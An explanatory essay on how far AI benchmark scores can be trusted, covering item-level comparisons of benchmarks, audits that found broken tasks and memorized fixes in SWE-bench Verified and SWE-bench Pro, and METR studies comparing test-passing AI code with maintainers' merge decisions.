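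The researchers also looked at individual questions, using item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question as the opponent. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted the formula twice, first with one ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared how well the two versions predicted answers that they had kept out of the fitting. Their measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

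Modelling separate abilities for the two benchmarks in a pair raised the AUC by only 0.011 when one tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. These gains are no stronger evidence for separating knowledge from reasoning than for separating one reasoning test from another. The method can detect a difference where there is one. The gain was 0.062 when refusal tests, which check whether a model declines harmful requests, were paired with over-refusal tests, which check whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that do well on one of these tend to do badly on the other.

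A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared topic did. In a regression on tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared topic. Benchmarks that used a model judge formed a separate group, and a multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. The regression can separate the two effects only roughly, because the benchmarks' creators did not vary topic and format independently.

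Agreement between rankings is also indirect evidence. Tests labelled as safety tests often agreed weakly or not at all, but safety covers many behaviours, and two sound tests may measure different ones. Researchers have to read the questions to find out what each test measures, as they did with BBQ. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, is a tool for similar question-by-question audits.

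### Faults in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench uses hidden tests to check a model's solution. The developers of the software being fixed wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so other valid fixes may fail them.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a version meant to avoid this problem. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. By early 2026, progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

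The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required an implementation detail that the description did not specify, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. One of these tasks came from a change that had fixed three bugs in the same function. The tests covered all three bugs but the description covered only one, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

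The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model did not solve consistently. That choice also made the audit better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. If a task's tests are too weak to catch a wrong solution, a model will seem to solve it consistently, and the task will not be among the 138.

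OpenAI also found one problem that raises scores. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so those tasks were probably in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. If it solved all 31 from memory, memorization added about 6 percentage points to its score. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page.

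Scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision; this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

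| Defect | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A correct solution fails over an unstated detail | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests require something the prompt leaves out | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to behaviour that the tests reject | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes | Too high |

A single whitespace character can determine whether a solution passes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

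The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Such tests inflate scores, and they may be harder to notice than other defects because nothing visibly fails.

### From a count of faults to a corrected score

Knowing that about 30% of the tasks are broken is not enough to correct a score of 80.3%. A model with that score passes 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right about the 249 broken ones, 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests were the main problem in only about 69 of the 249, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks whose main defect should have made them harder. A model might pass such a task by guessing the missing requirement, working it out from the surrounding code, or remembering the original fix.

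The model's success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 70%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if it passed only 105 of them. Most audits only count the broken tasks, but an evaluator who wants to narrow this range has to score the model again on the sound tasks alone or repair the broken ones, as Buchanan and colleagues did with Terminal-Bench.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

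Even without broken tasks, a benchmark would check only what the code does when the tests run. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared the two standards on the same code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to be merged into the projects' code.

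| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code-quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Submissions that passed were much more likely to work but, in this very small sample, only slightly more likely to be documented and no more likely to have clean formatting. Although a reviewer would have rejected the passing submissions, METR estimated that a person could make one ready in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on an average task.

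The study had no human baseline, so METR's staff, who did the reviewing, might have rejected all 15 because their standards were impossibly high. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) added a human baseline. ("PRs" are pull requests, proposed changes to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing who or what had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. For the baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier.

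The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes and between a third and a half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. To allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency, METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the passing AI changes were acceptable, and the models' average score was 24 points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

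The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on 47 reviews. Sampling error alone would allow a true baseline from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. The baseline also does not measure how well people do on a first attempt, because human developers had usually revised their changes after comments from reviewers, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

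The later study also used a more lenient standard than the first. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in all four passing submissions in 2025. The tasks were also smaller. Human solutions changed an average of 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. The maintainers rejected some changes for style, but they rejected others because the changes broke other code or did not fix the bug. For changes that failed in these ways, the automatic score was too high even as a measure of working code.

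METR found little sign of tests failing valid changes. Maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding of 82 faulty tasks because OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject working code, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular change was good enough to accept. A change can fail an unfair test and also be badly written. With only 27 tasks in METR's sample, the true share of tasks with a wrongly failed change could also be as high as 19%.

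The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. In METR's data, maintainers' acceptance rates appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference was not significant at the 5% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

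Someone who needs a script to run once may care only whether it passes the tests, but a maintainer has to work with the code for years. Epoch AI adds that SWE-bench Verified mainly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects, so neither rate necessarily applies to a company's private code.

### When rankings survive inaccurate scores

Statisticians advise keeping test questions secret, because developers who repeatedly tune their models to the same test will inflate their scores. Machine-learning researchers instead put their tests online and competed on them for years. In a Quanta Magazine interview, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". They guided real progress even though, by the usual rules, they should have failed.

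Hardt's explanation in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when accuracies do not. His examples include ImageNot, a dataset as large as the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet but deliberately very different in content. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, so someone choosing between the designs could have relied on the ImageNet ranking even if the accuracy percentages did not carry over.

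Language models are harder to rank, partly because each developer chooses its own training data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, note that benchmarks give conflicting rankings even when they are supposed to test similar skills. When they gave every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing, the rankings agreed much better. Unequal preparation may therefore cause much of the disagreement. But the new rankings measure how good a model can become with training, which is more useful to a company that plans to train the model further than to someone who will use it as it is.

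The repairs to Terminal-Bench barely changed its ranking of models, but a fault that only some models can get around may change the order. Suppose 82 of 500 tasks are impossible, model A solves 340 of the rest, and model B solves 320. A scores 68% and B scores 64%, compared with 81% and 77% on the sound tasks alone, so A leads either way. If B has also memorized the fixes for 31 of the impossible tasks, its score rises to 70% and it overtakes A.

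Format can also affect models unequally. The researchers who studied BBQ compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an older collection of results, on 14 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of them but 0.25 on the other four, where free-form answers had to match a label exactly. The lower correlation is probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. Only three models appeared in both collections, so these correlations are rough.

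In METR's study, the ranking of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 may depend on the metric. The two effectively tied on passing tests, with GPT-5 passing on 61 tasks and Opus on 60. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, so a maintainer would have had reason to prefer Opus.
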